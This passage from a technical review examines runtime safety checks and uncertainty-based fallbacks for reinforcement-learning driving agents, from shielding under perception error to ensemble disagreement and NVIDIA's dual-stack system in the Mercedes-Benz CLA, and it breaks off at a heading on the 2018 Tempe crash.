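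| Driver | Crossing time, no noise | Interference cost, no noise | Crossing time, noise of 2 m and 4 m/s | Interference cost, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7 s | 84 | 7.8 s | 92 |
| Adjustable agent, fastest setting | 9.8 s | 25 | 8.8 s | 43 |
| Adjustable agent, most comfortable setting | 11.7 s | 10 | 11.1 s | 26 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.0 s | 11 | 21.4 s | 14 |

The adjustable agent takes about half as long as the deep Q-network and needs far less correction than the rule-based driver. The comparison slightly favors the adjustable agent, because the researchers tried ten values of α and reported the best one for each measure. When they raised the noise to 5 m and 10 m/s, far above the training level, the adjustable agent needed more interference, though a lower α reduced it. The deep Q-network's cost stayed low at every noise level.

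No driver collided in the 30 benchmark scenarios. This is partly because the simulator limits noise to three standard deviations, the same error the check allows for. With an ordinary bell curve, 0.135% of readings would exceed that limit in the dangerous direction. At 12,000 decisions an hour, that is about 16 distance readings an hour for a car always in view. Most would be harmless, because the check also assumes the worst speed error and the worst driving at the same moment. But real perception errors can be far larger than a bell curve predicts and can last for many decisions. For the tests at higher noise, the paper reports interference costs but no collision counts.

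The margins apply only to cars that perception detects. The check also allows for cars hidden behind obstacles, but neither the check nor the guarantee covers a car that perception misses in plain view. If a separate radar detected something on a stretch of road that the object list showed as empty, the check could treat that stretch as hidden and assume a car was there.

### Memory for cars that perception has lost

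In an earlier study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) used memory to deal with missing cars. They combined a deep Q-network with a precomputed table of success probabilities, the method the previous section described for a left turn. Both parts assume exact positions, so they added five recurrent networks that estimate the true scene from the history of noisy reports.

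Each of the five networks outputs a position, heading and speed for one car and one pedestrian, along with the probability that each is present. The networks trained on different parts of 3,000 simulated trajectories, so their estimates differ when the reports are ambiguous. The five estimates together form the agent's belief about the scene. If an obstacle blocks the view, the estimated probability that a car is behind it rises with time, because cars in the simulator appear at a constant rate. For busier scenes, the software examines every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and judges each action by its worst result.

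The simulated perception had errors of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, missed 10% of visible road users and sometimes detected one that was not there. A rule-based driver collided less often with the five networks than without them. The drivers that also used the table of success probabilities had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. With the five networks but no table, the reinforcement learning agent still collided more often than the rule-based driver, so better estimates did not make the check unnecessary.

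The table's guarantee does not cover the five networks. They can remember a car through a short gap in detection, but nothing limits how wrong they can be about a car that perception has never reported. The sensor model treats misses in successive frames as independent, so the simulations hardly ever included the long misses described earlier. Bouton and colleagues also assume that the swapped identities described earlier never occur. A second sensor would give the networks another report to compare, but they would have to learn from realistic data how often both sensors fail at once.

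### Sets of possible scenes

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a set of answers that has a stated chance of containing the true one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used it to adapt a check designed for perfect perception. The construction has five steps:

1. For every possible true state, calculate which actions keep the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps at or below a limit λ, assuming the best choices afterwards.
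2. Collect images with known true states that the perception network did not train on. Record the probability that the network gives to the true state in each.
3. Find a cut-off that a chosen share of these probabilities reach, such as 95%, with a small correction for the sample size.
4. In operation, treat every state whose probability reaches the cut-off as possible.
5. Allow only the actions that step 1 permits in all of these states.

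In the running example, suppose that the gap is known to be 30 m but the closing speed is uncertain.

| Possible closing speed | Actions that leave a way out |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s | All four |
| 10 m/s | Maintain speed, brake, brake hard |
| 12 m/s | Brake hard |
| 16 m/s | None |

If the set contains 8 and 10 m/s, the agent can choose among three actions. If it also contains 12 m/s, the agent can only brake hard. If 16 m/s is added too, no action passes, a situation that Scarbro and colleagues call "stuck". A car could still brake hard, but without a guarantee.

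The 95% is an average over all images. If 1% of images show a pedestrian at night, the set could omit the true state in all of those and in 4% of the others, and still contain it 95% of the time overall. The average also applies only if the images in operation come from the same mix of situations as the calibration images (the formal condition, exchangeability, is slightly weaker). An agent changes that mix by choosing where it goes. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

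If perception is perfect and the agent never gets stuck, its risk of failure within n steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even at the strictest setting used, λ = 0.1, this limit is 96% for 30 steps.

The method has not been tested on driving. Scarbro and colleagues simulated an airplane following the center line of a taxiway, using a small wheeled robot with a camera in place of the airplane. The task has 15 states and no other traffic. The check generally reduced failures, but higher confidence levels produced larger sets, and the agent then got stuck more often.

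A prediction set protects against a missed car only if it still includes "car ahead" when the detector reports an empty lane. Adding uncertainty to the position of each detected car would not achieve this, because a missed car has no estimated position. A second sensor could supply its own prediction set, and the check could then allow for every state in either set. Together, two 95% sets would contain the true state 99.75% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 95% of the time if their errors always coincided. In both cases, the extra states would leave the agent fewer permitted actions.

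### Error rates from limited data

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the history of reports as well as the latest one. Because engineers can only estimate how often perception fails, the method learns a range for each perception probability, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did for each probability in the traffic model described in the previous section.

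1. For each true state, count how often perception gives each possible report, and calculate a confidence interval for the rate. If perception missed none of 300 recorded cars, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 1.2%.
2. After each action and report, update the agent's belief for all error rates within the intervals. This produces a range of beliefs instead of one.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability in that range that a perfect-perception check would allow it.
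4. Permit the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, which could stand for a clear lane and a car ahead. The belief that the lane is clear is between 40% and 60% at first. Perception then reports a clear lane, which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the lane is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when a car is there. The lowest possible belief in a clear lane is now

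0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If accelerating is safe only in a clear lane, the check permits it at a threshold of 0.5 and rejects it at 0.6. A usable threshold for driving would have to be much higher.

The exact range of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute after a few steps, so the software computes a simpler range that always contains it. As a result, the check may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an action that the exact calculation would reject.

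The guarantee depends on the intervals computed from the recorded data containing the true error rates, which they do with a chosen confidence. If they do, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps the system safe for one step when the state is known. If γ is 1 and β is 0.95, this lower bound is 36% for 20 steps. With the same γ, guaranteeing a 99% chance of staying safe for an hour at one decision per second would require a β of about 0.999997.

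Scarbro and Mangal tested the interval check with a deep Q-network on four small tasks, none of them road driving. In the taxiway task, 35.5% of 200 runs failed and 15.5% got stuck with a check that used a single belief based on the estimated rates. With the interval check, 25.5% failed and 21.5% got stuck. In a grid with obstacles that the agent could barely observe, the interval check reduced failures from 16% to 6% but increased stuck runs from 52% to 80%. Each check used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

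The interval check was also compared with the conformal check on the conformal study's perception data. At its safest setting, the conformal check failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed only 2%. The interval check failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. Neither result would be acceptable on a road, and much of the conformal check's lower failure rate came from getting stuck in most runs.

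Computation is another obstacle to using the interval check in a car. The check was practical for tasks with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344. The previous section's grid for one car and one pedestrian has about 23 million states. A faster variant based on sampled beliefs handled all four tasks, but it lacks the same guarantee.

This method can represent a missed car directly, as the report "clear lane" in the state "car ahead", which a margin around a reported position cannot do. The belief also retains a car that perception reported a moment ago. But the guarantee holds only if the true error rate stays within its interval regardless of what happened in earlier frames. In the earlier example, the miss rate was 10% overall but rose to 90% after a miss, so a narrow interval around 10% would be wrong when the car disappears for several frames. Engineers could add the cause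 of the misses, such as glare, to the state, but this would enlarge a model that is already difficult to compute.

A second sensor could reduce the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent considers a car ahead 50% likely, and a sensor that misses 10% of cars and never reports one that isn't there shows a clear lane. The probability of a car falls to 9%. If a second sensor with the same error rates and independent errors also shows a clear lane, it falls to 1%. If both sensors always miss the same cars, it stays at 9%, so the data would have to include how often both miss the same car.

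### Correcting the scene instead of the action

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) change the perceived scene on which the driving decision is based, rather than the decision itself. Before the car drives, they collect pairs of true states and perception outputs in many kinds of weather and use them to train a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights vary at random, so repeated queries with the same perception output return a set of true states that could have produced it.

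On the road, the software discards any state from which even a controller with accurate information could not guarantee safety. It then passes the riskiest remaining state to the controller. Risk rises as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead or the edge of the lane, or turns away from the lane's direction. If perception estimates a gap of 40 m and the remaining states have gaps from 28 to 42 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 28 m.

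Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe when its information is accurate, the set must always contain the true state, and a command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The third condition is plausible for braking behind a single car. It is harder to satisfy for steering, because a correction that suits a car near the left edge of its lane is wrong for one near the right edge. If the set contains both positions, steering for the riskier one can put the car in more danger.

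They tested the method on driving in the CARLA simulator, with three conventional controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather. With exact data, all 54 combinations were safe. With camera-based perception, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 of them, which were all the runs in fog or rain. The controllers already included an emergency-braking formula from the safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but it used the same faulty readings. (Braking would not have prevented every lane departure in any case.)

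The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and left the nine safe runs safe. On average, the recovered runs took 2.8% longer than the same runs with exact data. Miao and colleagues found that the true state was sometimes outside the set in the 12 runs that remained unsafe, and they consider this the cause. But in separate test data, the set contained the true state for only 91.2% of readings, so the true state was probably outside the set at times in some of the recovered runs too. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, which suggests that some controllers tolerate this better than others.

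None of the controllers used reinforcement learning. A trained agent that still fails sometimes does not meet the first condition, because it can choose an unsafe action even with accurate information. The correction would therefore have to supply a cautious scene to both the agent and a runtime check. The riskiest scene might also differ from the training data, which could increase the agent's approximation error.

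When perception misses the car ahead completely, the correction helps only if the set includes states with a car at the true distance. This depends on whether the training data contained similar misses. A radar reading could add such states when the camera detects nothing. It could also remove clearly wrong states, so that the vehicle would not brake for them.

### A check with its own detector

Bansal and colleagues give the check a way to find obstacles that the learned driver has missed. It groups lidar points into objects with a conventional algorithm that contains no neural network. Earlier work on this algorithm showed that it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

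y ≥ k × x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The check can therefore guarantee to find a low obstacle only at short range, which limits the speed at which the car can be sure of stopping. If the guaranteed range is 60 m and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 22 m/s, without allowing for reaction time.

When the learned driver misses an obstacle that matters, the check brakes. An earlier version treated every obstacle in view as a threat, including those in the next lane. The new version uses the learned driver's lane detection to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

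Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds when the check uses lane data, despite the apparent return of the shared-input problem. The proof assumes that lane detection is correct and that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. The researchers argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. If both functions fail, however, the check may place a missed obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake for it, so the risk is higher than without lane data. Their definition of independence allows both functions to use the same camera. In their CARLA tests, both outputs come from a single network, so poor visibility could affect them together.

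The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away and that the sensors work. The CARLA tests used parked obstacles in clear daylight without other traffic, and the researchers deliberately introduced the missed detections. The learned driver also receives lidar data, so the check has an independent detection method but not an independent sensor. Both the driver and the check could miss an obstacle that returns too few lidar points.

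A sensor that the agent does not use would remove this link. If its failures were independent of the agent's, the joint failure rate would be the product of the two failure rates, and in the earlier example it would fall from 1 in 4,000 scenes to 1 in 2.8 million. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, so the real rate for that pair would lie between those two figures. Engineers would have to measure it by recording how often both sensors miss the same object.

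## Fallbacks triggered by the network's own uncertainty

The checks described so far compare each proposed action with a model of traffic, but a car can encounter situations that the model leaves out. Another kind of check uses no traffic model and instead measures how uncertain the network's value estimates are. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the car takes a fallback action.

### Ensembles with fixed random parts

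A single deep Q-network does not indicate how much training data supports its Q-values. An ensemble is a set of several networks trained on different samples of the agent's experience. Their estimates should differ more in scenes with less training data, so the spread of the estimates measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training can reduce.

Training the networks on different samples may not produce enough spread in their predictions. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if every reward so far has been zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states they have never seen. In the running example, only collisions have a nonzero reward, so networks trained on few crashes could all rate an unfamiliar scene as harmless.

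Osband and colleagues add a fixed random part, or prior function, to each network. Network k calculates

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β × p_k(s, a),

where f_k is a trainable network, p_k is a second network whose random weights never change, and β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. Suppose the random part is +30 in one network and −20 in another, and the true value is −81. With enough data, the trainable parts learn −111 and −61, so both sums are −81. In a scene without data, the trainable parts have not learned to cancel the random parts, and the sums will probably differ.

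### Quantile networks and the spread of returns

A Q-value is an average, so even an exact one doesn't show how much outcomes vary. In the earlier case where accelerating causes a crash 1% of the time, the Q-value is −0.81, but individual returns have a standard deviation of about 8 points. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce this spread, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

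A quantile network estimates the spread of the total reward. It takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the level that the total reward falls below with probability τ. For an action with a 10% chance of a crash, the output at τ = 0.05 should be the value of a crash, and the output at τ = 0.5 the value of an ordinary run. Training penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently depending on τ. At τ = 0.1, it penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the output settles where 10% of total rewards lie below it.

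### What the two measures can detect

Disagreement within an ensemble roughly reflects approximation error, but only the part that differs between networks. Suppose five networks estimate the values of accelerating and braking hard at a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s, where the true values are −81 for accelerating and 0 for braking hard. The check rejects any action whose estimates have a standard deviation above 10 points.

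| Network | Accelerate, estimates differ | Accelerate, estimates agree | Brake hard, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | −30 | −1 | −16 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −15 |
| 4 | −26 | −2 | −13 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −17 |
| Average | −13 | −2 | −15 |
| Standard deviation | 12.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Accelerating has the higher average in both cases, so without the check the agent would accelerate and crash. The check rejects the acceleration when the estimates differ, and the car brakes hard. It allows the acceleration when they agree, even though their average is 79 points too high.

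*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that an ensemble's expected squared error depends on both the error of its average and the variance of its estimates. When the five estimates agree, the variance contributes less than 0.01% of the expected squared error.

Perception error can also make the networks agree on a wrong value. If the perception system misreports the closing speed as 8 m/s, as in an earlier example, five accurate networks would all receive that speed and estimate a value near zero for accelerating. Their estimates are likely to differ only if the input is unlike the training data, for example because two cars overlap.

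The spread of returns is an equally imperfect measure of perception noise. A quantile network trained with realistic noise can learn that returns vary widely when the reported scene is close to a dangerous one. A network trained on exact positions learns only about other sources of randomness, such as whether another driver will turn. Neither can learn about an error that was absent from training, such as a sensor that has since gone out of alignment.

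### Tests on a simulated highway and at junctions

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) used ten networks with prior functions to drive a 16 m truck and trailer on a one-way highway. Each experience had a 50% chance of entering each network's training data. They measured an action's uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its ten Q-values divided by their mean. This settled at about 0.01 for the chosen actions in ordinary traffic, so they set the threshold at 0.02. The agent takes the best action whose uncertainty is below the threshold. If there is none, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

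The researchers left the check off in ordinary test traffic and turned it on in situations absent from training. In one, a car stood still 300 m ahead of the truck and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary deep Q-network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave the highest value to maintaining speed, but its uncertainty exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped car came within the 200 m sensor range. The fallback needs 78 m to stop the truck from 25 m/s, so there was ample room.

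In another situation, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. The check rejected a lane change, which had a coefficient above 0.025, but allowed gentle braking, which had a coefficient of about 0.015. These staged situations show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail in unfamiliar traffic.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) also applied the method, to junctions with up to four other vehicles. In ordinary test runs, 99% of chosen actions had a coefficient below 0.15, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The trained agent occasionally collided in these runs without the check, but never with it. The test had 100 different episodes, so a collision-free result only shows, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 3%.

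The other vehicles had preferred speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training. When the researchers tested speeds of up to 20 m/s, the check prevented most collisions. The car used the fallback in a larger share of episodes as the other vehicles' speed increased.

This measure depends on where the reward scale puts zero, because it divides by the mean. In the table above, the differing estimates for accelerating have a coefficient of 0.95 in absolute value. Adding 100 points to every return would not change which action is best, but it would lower the coefficient to 0.14, below the junction study's threshold.

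Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, instead used variances to measure both kinds of uncertainty. Their agent has ten quantile networks with prior functions. Its epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the networks' average returns, and its aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across quantiles after averaging over the networks. If either exceeds its limit, the fallback stops the truck before the junction where possible.

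The truck had to cross dense traffic at a junction where obstacles blocked part of the view. The researchers made the other cars ignore the truck, which caused more collisions and made the differences between agents clearer. They trained each agent five times and tested it in 1,000 episodes. The limits in the table are standard deviations, on a scale where crossing earns 10 points and a collision loses 10.

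| Agent | Limit on spread of returns | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble with prior functions | None | None | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ensemble of quantile networks | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble of quantile networks | 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble of quantile networks | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
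| Ensemble of quantile networks | 1.0 | None | 0 | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble of quantile networks | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 48.9 s |

Much of the improvement over the deep Q-network came from better training, before any fallback was active. The two limits together then made a small further improvement, from about three collisions in 1,000 episodes to none. They added much less time than a strict limit on the spread of returns alone.

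Engineers can change these limits after training. They can instead train the agent to avoid risk, as the Karlsruhe study did with an adjustable setting. In sparse traffic, risk-averse training reduced the collision rate of Hoel and colleagues' agent from 10.8% to 0.1%, but increased the average crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

The variance calculation uses 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at τ = 1/32. If the network learned the quantile function exactly, a crash with a probability below about 3% would not affect any of them. The variance can reflect such rare crashes only if the trained network smooths the function's jump between crashes and normal runs.

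The researchers also raised the crossing cars' top speed from 15 m/s, the highest in training, to as much as 25 m/s. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions rose sharply. For the ensemble without quantiles, a strict limit reduced collisions to almost zero, but more runs timed out. The number of networks and the size of their random parts had little effect on driving in familiar traffic but strongly affected how well the ensemble detected unfamiliar traffic. Good results in familiar traffic are therefore weak evidence that the check will work in unfamiliar traffic.

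All three studies used exact positions and speeds for the vehicles within view. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues left the effect of sensor noise to future work.

### Driving systems from 2025 and 2026

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty-triggered fallback on a planner trained without reinforcement learning to score possible paths. When the scores were spread too evenly across different directions, the fallback replaced the chosen path with a similar one from a list of 20 generally high-scoring paths. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, but the score for progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2.

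In a separate test, this measure flagged 62.8% of failures. The reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 24% of the other frames, which brings the total to about 30% of all frames. Replacing 30% of paths could not reduce average progress that much, so the two tests probably differed in some way, and it is uncertain how much the fallback reduces progress.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, running one network five times with random parts switched off each time and comparing the results. Across about 113,000 simulated drives in Waymo scenes, 14.96% of the most uncertain tenth ended in a collision, a road departure or a failure to finish, compared with 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth.

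Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty to make training harder and did not test it as a trigger for a fallback, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well such a trigger could work. The average rates of the three kinds of failure add up to 3.58%, so the most uncertain tenth of drives contains roughly 42% of all failures. A fallback triggered for that tenth would miss more than half of the failures, and 85% of the drives it interrupted would have succeeded anyway.

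Dropout has its own weakness as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread of its predictions stays the same when every training record is repeated many times, although repeated observations should reduce uncertainty.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, argue that fallbacks with a fixed threshold depend too much on the scenario and on how the engineer sets the threshold. Their agent for junctions without signals instead uses uncertainty from five quantile networks with prior functions to adjust a control barrier function. The safety condition loosens when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens when it is above. It tightens twice as fast beyond the 97.5th percentile.

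Their comparison for left turns in dense traffic counts collisions and traffic-rule violations together.

| Version | Violations | Stuck until time ran out | Successful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 15.5% | 1.2% | 83.3% |
| Filter with a fixed condition | 3.4% | 88.1% | 8.5% |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 7.9% | 5.8% | 86.3% |

The adjustment made the filter usable, but more than doubled the violations compared with the fixed condition. It also weakens the guarantee, because a looser condition allows the safety value h to fall below zero, and the condition is looser in about 95% of decisions. If all five networks agree on a wrong value, uncertainty is low, so the filter gives the agent more freedom despite the error.

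### Setting a threshold from known cases

In 2020, Hoel and colleagues chose their thresholds based on uncertainty in ordinary traffic. This method controls how often the fallback interrupts normal driving, but not how many dangerous decisions it catches. If the threshold were at the 99th percentile of that uncertainty, an agent deciding four times a second would exceed it about 144 times per hour. A higher threshold reduces these interruptions but lets more dangerous decisions through.

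Engineers can instead set the threshold using cases already known to be dangerous. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity grids, finds critical states in data that the agent did not train on and sets the threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen share of them. For driving, engineers could collect 60 dangerous scenes that the agent did not train on and set the threshold just below the lowest uncertainty among them. They could then be 95% confident that the fallback would miss no more than about 5% of similar scenes. This limit does not apply to kinds of danger that the 60 scenes do not include.

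*SEVI* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on real machines, uses separate thresholds for predicted risk and epistemic uncertainty. The risk threshold lets a fallback catch actions that the network rates as dangerous even when its uncertainty is low, but the fallback still misses dangerous actions that the network rates as safe with low uncertainty.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

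Networks in an ensemble often make similar errors because they share a design and learn from the same simulator. Each of Hoel and colleagues' networks has a 50% chance of receiving each record, so any two share about half of their records. If no driver in the simulator ever brakes suddenly, none of the networks can learn about sudden braking. The networks' fixed random parts may make them disagree in an unfamiliar scene, but not where plentiful data supports the same wrong value.

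*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that even Q-networks trained on entirely separate parts of a dataset differ very little in practice, so the differences between them understate the uncertainty. The ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) consists of separate output layers on one shared network, so an error in the shared part affects every member.

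Suppose each of five networks has random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the five estimates typically has an error of 8.9 points, and the estimates have a spread of 17.9. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the error of the average grows to 19.2 points while the spread shrinks to 5.7. A check that limits the spread to 10 points would usually reject the more accurate average and accept the less accurate one. With the same correlation, using 100 networks would reduce the error only to 19.0 points.

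*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a general version of this result for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. Without outside information or further assumptions, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured shared errors in 17 models that answer questions about images. Even between models from different families, errors had an average correlation of 0.53, and the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The correlation may be different in driving ensembles, but their members usually differ much less in design.

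For a driving agent, the outside information could come from a check based on a traffic model or from a sensor the agent does not use.

### A fallback that comes too late

Detecting uncertainty helps only if the fallback can still prevent a crash. In the running example, disagreement among the networks after the second acceleration comes too late. Unlike a check that keeps a verified fallback plan, an uncertainty threshold cannot guarantee that the fallback will start in time, because uncertainty may rise only after the last safe moment to brake.

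The fallback rule in the 2021 junction study has this limit. The fallback stops the truck before the junction if braking at 3 m/s² is enough, which takes 37.5 m from 15 m/s. If the truck is closer than that, the fallback carries out the agent's own choice, however uncertain the agent is. Hoel and colleagues chose this rule because a truck that always stopped could block the path of crossing traffic.

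The highway study's fallback also brakes hard without checking the distance to the vehicle behind. In all three studies, Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need an underlying safety layer as well. They suggest that uncertainty estimates could reduce how often that layer intervenes and could also identify scenes the agent should train on.

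## Evidence from production driving systems and public roads

Almost all the results so far come from simulation. Cars on public roads encounter real perception errors and real drivers, but outsiders seldom learn why a car chose a particular maneuver.

### What fleet statistics can measure

A fleet's crash rate includes crashes from every kind of failure, so two fleets can have the same rate even if perception errors cause most crashes in one and the driving policy causes most in the other. Where a human supervises the car, the rate also depends on how often that person takes over in time.

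Even the total accident rate takes a great deal of driving to establish. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, give a target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, which would match the average human driver in Germany. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 300,000 hours without an accident, or 18 million km at 60 km/h. Human drivers travel hundreds of millions of kilometers between fatal accidents. An early Waymo comparison they cite found fewer minor accidents than human drivers have, but it covered just over 7 million miles, which was too little to compare fatal accidents.

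More driving makes the estimate of the rate more precise but doesn't separate the rate's causes. A software update can also change the rate, so distance driven with an older version is weaker evidence about the current version.

To connect crashes with reinforcement learning, researchers would also need to know how a company trained its policy. Companies rarely disclose this. NVIDIA is a good example because it has published more about its driving software than most companies.

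### NVIDIA's learned driver and its safety stack

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA's Level 2 driving system, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. NVIDIA describes two software stacks that run in parallel. An end-to-end network does the ordinary driving, and a classical stack made of separate components provides redundancy and "safety guardrails". The classical stack therefore acts as a runtime check.

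In The Verge's interview *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, explains that the network turns camera images into a path and the classical stack checks that path at every frame, on the car's own computer. Engineers can verify each classical component against established car-safety standards, but not the network.

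NVIDIA's executives have given different accounts of how control passes between the stacks:

- Ali Kani, an NVIDIA vice president, used a right turn at a red light as his example when the journalist Ksenia Se rode in the car. The network may see room to turn, but where the law forbids it, the classical stack blocks the turn.
- Chief executive Jensen Huang described a switch based on confidence, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). When confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" hands control to the simpler stack.
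- Sarah Tariq, another vice president, described a choice between two paths, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). The car takes the safer and more comfortable one, which is usually the network's.

One system could switch on confidence, test every path and choose between paths, but each method has a different weakness. A switch based on confidence leaves the network in control when it is confident but wrong. An ensemble check has the same problem when all its members agree on a wrong value. Testing every path can catch that error if the classical stack perceives the scene correctly. Choosing between paths requires a rule for weighing comfort against safety. NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software mentions "fail-safe checks" but doesn't give a switching rule or the number of interventions.

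It is also unclear which sensors the two stacks share. NVIDIA claims redundancy across "sensing, planning and execution", and according to its product page, the classical stack has safety-certified perception software, but separate software can still read the same cameras. Se lists cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors in the CLA, but no lidar, and RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip. NVIDIA's descriptions of the CLA do not assign these sensors to either stack. If both stacks rely on the cameras, glare could cause perception errors in both at once, which is the shared-input failure described earlier.

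The check may also use out-of-date traffic positions. Wu puts the network's delay at under 100 milliseconds and says classical stacks usually take several hundred. If the CLA's classical stack takes 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 25 m/s will have moved 7.5 m from the position the stack uses to check a new path.

In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA mentioned tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors and corrupted results. Such monitors can catch a malfunction, but not a wrong decision that the hardware computed correctly.

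### Whether the CLA's network had reinforcement learning

NVIDIA publishes instructions for training Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model with 10 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model first learns from recorded driving and then practices in a simulator. The example reward adds points for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road. The default algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same scene and does not train a critic, so errors in Q-values do not affect this stage. The policy network is still an approximation.

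The link to the CLA is indirect. According to Se, the open Alpamayo models are large "teachers" from which NVIDIA distills a smaller network for the car. Distillation trains the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs, so reinforcement learning could affect the car's driving even if the small network never received a reward. The smaller size matters because such models have to fit the computing power and response time available on board, as NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains.

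Other accounts suggest that reinforcement learning had little or no role in the current car. RoboHorizon reports that the network learned from "countless hours of human driving". The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Nvidia, otonom sürüşte Tesla ve Waymo’yu yenmek istiyor*, describes reinforcement learning as something NVIDIA is still working on for a planned model. These accounts do not establish how NVIDIA trained the network in the CLA, so the car's record on the road cannot count as evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

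That record is also hard to interpret. During her ride, Se noticed brief hesitation and some braking for no apparent reason. The network may have chosen to brake, the perception system may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or the runtime check may have rejected a safe path. Neither a passenger nor someone counting such events across a fleet can tell which happened.

The CLA earned the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety testing program, and NVIDIA says its software contributed to the result. The tests cover features such as automatic emergency braking, but they do not measure how often the classical stack catches a mistake by the network.

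### The 2018 crash in Tempe

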